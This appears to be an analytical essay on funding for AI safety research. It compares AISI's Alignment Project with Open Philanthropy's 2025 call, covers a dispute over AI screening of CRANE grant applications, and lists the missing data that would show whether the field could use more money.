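Future counts will be even harder to interpret because AI agents can search for suitable calls and gather the information for a bid with little help. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) reported that experts had warned such agents could flood competitions further. If AISI ran the same call in 2027 and received 2,000 applications, that would not show that the field had more than doubled.

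Penalties are unlikely to reverse the trend. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows UKRI to reject an application, or ban the applicant indefinitely, if someone commits research misconduct with these tools. But it doesn't penalise a researcher who uses AI honestly to write three proposals instead of one.

### The dispute over AI screening at CRANE

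Funders have also begun to use AI to read applications. In September 2026 this caused a dispute over a call by CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network that UKRI supports. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before any human read them, and that academics were dismayed.

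The call was small: CRANE (2026) offered up to about £580,000 in total and no more than £50,000 per project, enough for 11 grants of the maximum size. Applicants could use AI to write their proposals, and CRANE told them that it might use AI "in initial assessment", but also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. Applicants could reasonably have taken this to mean that a person would look at every proposal, although the panel's control over the ranking would not help a team whose proposal never reached it.

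Within two weeks, CRANE had agreed to repeat the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). This left little time, because CRANE had told teams to plan for a start between October and December.

The episode also shows that application counts depend on what the funder treats as an application. CRANE required an expression of interest before the full proposal, but it needed only names, a title, some keywords and a budget range, which takes a few minutes. Suppose 150 teams send one in, 100 of them write full proposals, an AI tool passes 50 and the panel funds 12. The funder could then report a success rate of 8, 12 or 24 per cent, depending on whether it counts expressions of interest, full proposals or only the proposals that the AI tool passed.

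The repeat review could produce useful evidence about AI screening. If the tool's choices had nothing to do with quality, about half of the eventual winners should come from the proposals it rejected. If hardly any do, the tool was probably good at finding weak proposals, as long as the new reviewers didn't know which ones it had rejected. Others could learn from the results only if CRANE published them. They would be especially useful to AISI, which might want help screening its next 800 forms but has no public estimate of how many good ideas its own first stage missed.

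Reviewers at UKRI are under similar pressure. UKRI has tested a scheme in which applicants review each other's proposals, and reported that this cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65 per cent. The method suits a large call because each new application brings a new reviewer. For alignment, it would ease the shortage of qualified reviewers that AISI faced, though newcomers would be judging a subject they had only just begun to study.

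### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

The most relevant private comparison is a grant round that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a few months before the Alignment Project. Its *Request for Proposals* invited work on 21 topics in technical AI safety, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned and tests of AI control. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40m over five months and could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5m.

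The first form was 300 words long, a quarter of the length of AISI's. Applicants could submit several and did not have to be sure they would accept a grant. The funder described the call as partly "an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding" and therefore asked people to have a low bar for applying. These rules were a sensible way to discover ideas, but they make the number of applications nearly useless as a measure of the field's capacity to use money. Neither the number of applications nor the success rate appears to have been published.

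The amount the funder gave away is more informative. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety grants rose from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and that the call contributed to the increase. The letter doesn't give a figure for the call alone. But the increase of $111m was nearly three times the $40m the funder had planned to spend on the call, so the funder evidently found many more projects it wanted to support than in 2024.

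Open Philanthropy's *Senior Program Associate* job advertisement (2025) stated that the technical safety team had only three grantmakers. With more staff, Open Philanthropy hoped to investigate more of the promising proposals it received "instead of having to aggressively triage". At $157m for the year, each grantmaker was responsible for about $52m on average. Some good projects probably went unfunded because nobody had time to check them, even though the funder had enough money.

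This wasn't a new problem. In 2023 the head of the same team estimated in *New roles on my team* that it had recommended about $25m in the previous year, and thought that more staff could readily double that amount. The later growth supports this estimate, though the total did not clearly double until 2025. (*Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* puts the 2024 figure at $40m. Transformer's count of $12m for that year covers only alignment and oversight projects, a narrower category.)

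AISI opened its call for the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, about three and a half months after Open Philanthropy's main deadline of 15 April. If AISI still found about a hundred promising proposals after the largest private funder had searched the same field, there were more of them than either call alone could show. But some of AISI's applicants may have been teams that Open Philanthropy had turned down or had not had time to consider. AISI may also have found different people, since it put more weight on theory and on disciplines such as economics. Only a comparison of the two lists of applicants could show how much they overlapped.

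### Could the field use far more money?

The best evidence that the field could use more money is how quickly private funders have increased their giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352m, about six times the cost of funding the Alignment Project's whole shortlist. It still expects to turn down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

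Other funders are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a rough public tally from mid-2026, lists figures that add up to about $550m for AI safety in 2025 and about $1.8bn expected in 2026. The tally counts some money twice, because funders give to each other's programmes, and it covers much more than alignment. Even so, an extra £18m for AISI's 41 unfunded proposals would have been a small addition, since the field seems to have found uses for many times as much.

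The supply of people can also grow. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers, had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains around 100 at a time. It accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, though this rate is no better a measure of unused talent than the other success rates. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, which is good evidence that money spent on training can produce researchers within a few years. Coefficient Giving also gave $10m to help the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

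Some of the money a funder has committed will pay for higher costs instead of more research. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider larger budgets for computing and higher salaries. If a group hires 10 per cent more researchers and raises everyone's pay by 50 per cent, its salary bill rises by 65 per cent. Higher pay may be necessary to keep good researchers from leaving for AI companies, and more computing may let each of them do more. But spending can still grow much faster than useful output, and the results of the recent grants will take years to judge.

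Coefficient Giving also writes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". If this is right, another government call might mainly move researchers between projects. The shortage is probably worst among people experienced enough to lead new organisations. Growth in private funding also leaves governments with less attractive opportunities, because a funder with $1bn to give can pick many of the best alignment projects before a government has finished writing its call.

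There is a strong case that the field could use tens of millions of pounds more. Coefficient Giving received more promising proposals than it could investigate, and Irving said in late 2025 that AISI could not afford to fund all the promising ones it had received. Small projects could probably have made good use of another £20m or so at that time. The case is much weaker that a government could spend hundreds of millions a year well through open calls. Private funders have reached that scale mostly by finding organisations themselves and making very large grants, such as more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, an AI control laboratory. Those grants are little evidence that several hundred more university teams are ready to do good alignment work.

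### Which figures are missing?

Funders already hold most of the information that would improve these estimates.

| Missing figure | Question it would answer | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in rank order | Does quality fall sharply below the cutoff? | AISI |
| Sums requested | How much would the unfunded projects have cost? | AISI |
| Overlap between calls | How many different teams are looking for money? | AISI and Coefficient Giving together |
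| What rejected teams did next | Did the work depend on the grant? | AISI, through a survey |
| Results of the last projects funded | What did the extra money buy? | AISI, from about 2027 |

Scores would be most useful when averaged over groups of proposals. The difference between the 60th and 61st proposals is mostly luck, but the average for those ranked 61st to 80th is much more reliable. If that average were close to the one for those ranked 41st to 60th, at least 20 more projects would have been worth funding, at a cost of about £9m.

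The total amount requested is the easiest figure to publish, and the Australian Department of Defence has shown that a government can publish it without identifying anyone. AISI asked each team for a budget on the first form, which means it could replace the assumption of £450,000 per project with the amounts teams requested. It could give separate totals for cash and computing, and for shortlisted applications and the others.

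One organisation can have several funders at once. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, secured over $30m in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If a group like this asked three funders for the same £1m, adding up the requests would give £3m. Comparing applicants' names across calls would remove this double counting.

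The overlap could also help estimate how many good teams applied to neither call. Ecologists use a similar method to count the fish in a lake, marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose AISI found 100 promising teams, Open Philanthropy found 200, and 40 were on both lists. The estimated total would be 100 × 200 ÷ 40, or 500 teams, of which 240 had applied to neither. Researchers who hear about one call are likely to hear about the other too, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, but it would still be the first estimate of this kind based on data.

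AISI could send a short questionnaire to the 41 shortlisted teams it turned down, asking what happened to their projects. If 30 of them had found money elsewhere, their projects were good enough for another funder, but an extra £18m from AISI would have added much less than £18m of new research. If most had gone back to other subjects, the extra money might have kept them in the field.

Results from the last projects to win funding will take longest to arrive. If AISI's panel ranked the winners, it could compare the top 33 with those ranked 34 to 60, which the original £15m would not have covered. Many of the shorter projects should have published something by the end of 2027, and reviewers who don't know the original ranking could then assess the work.

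The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review* describes access to both funded and unfunded UKRI applications as rare, and the university's team needed a UKRI grant to study them. UKRI has since been opening up data on up to 2,000 proposals to researchers who want to test AI in peer review. AISI could do the same with its 800 applications, though it would need to protect the unpublished ideas of teams that still hope to fund them.
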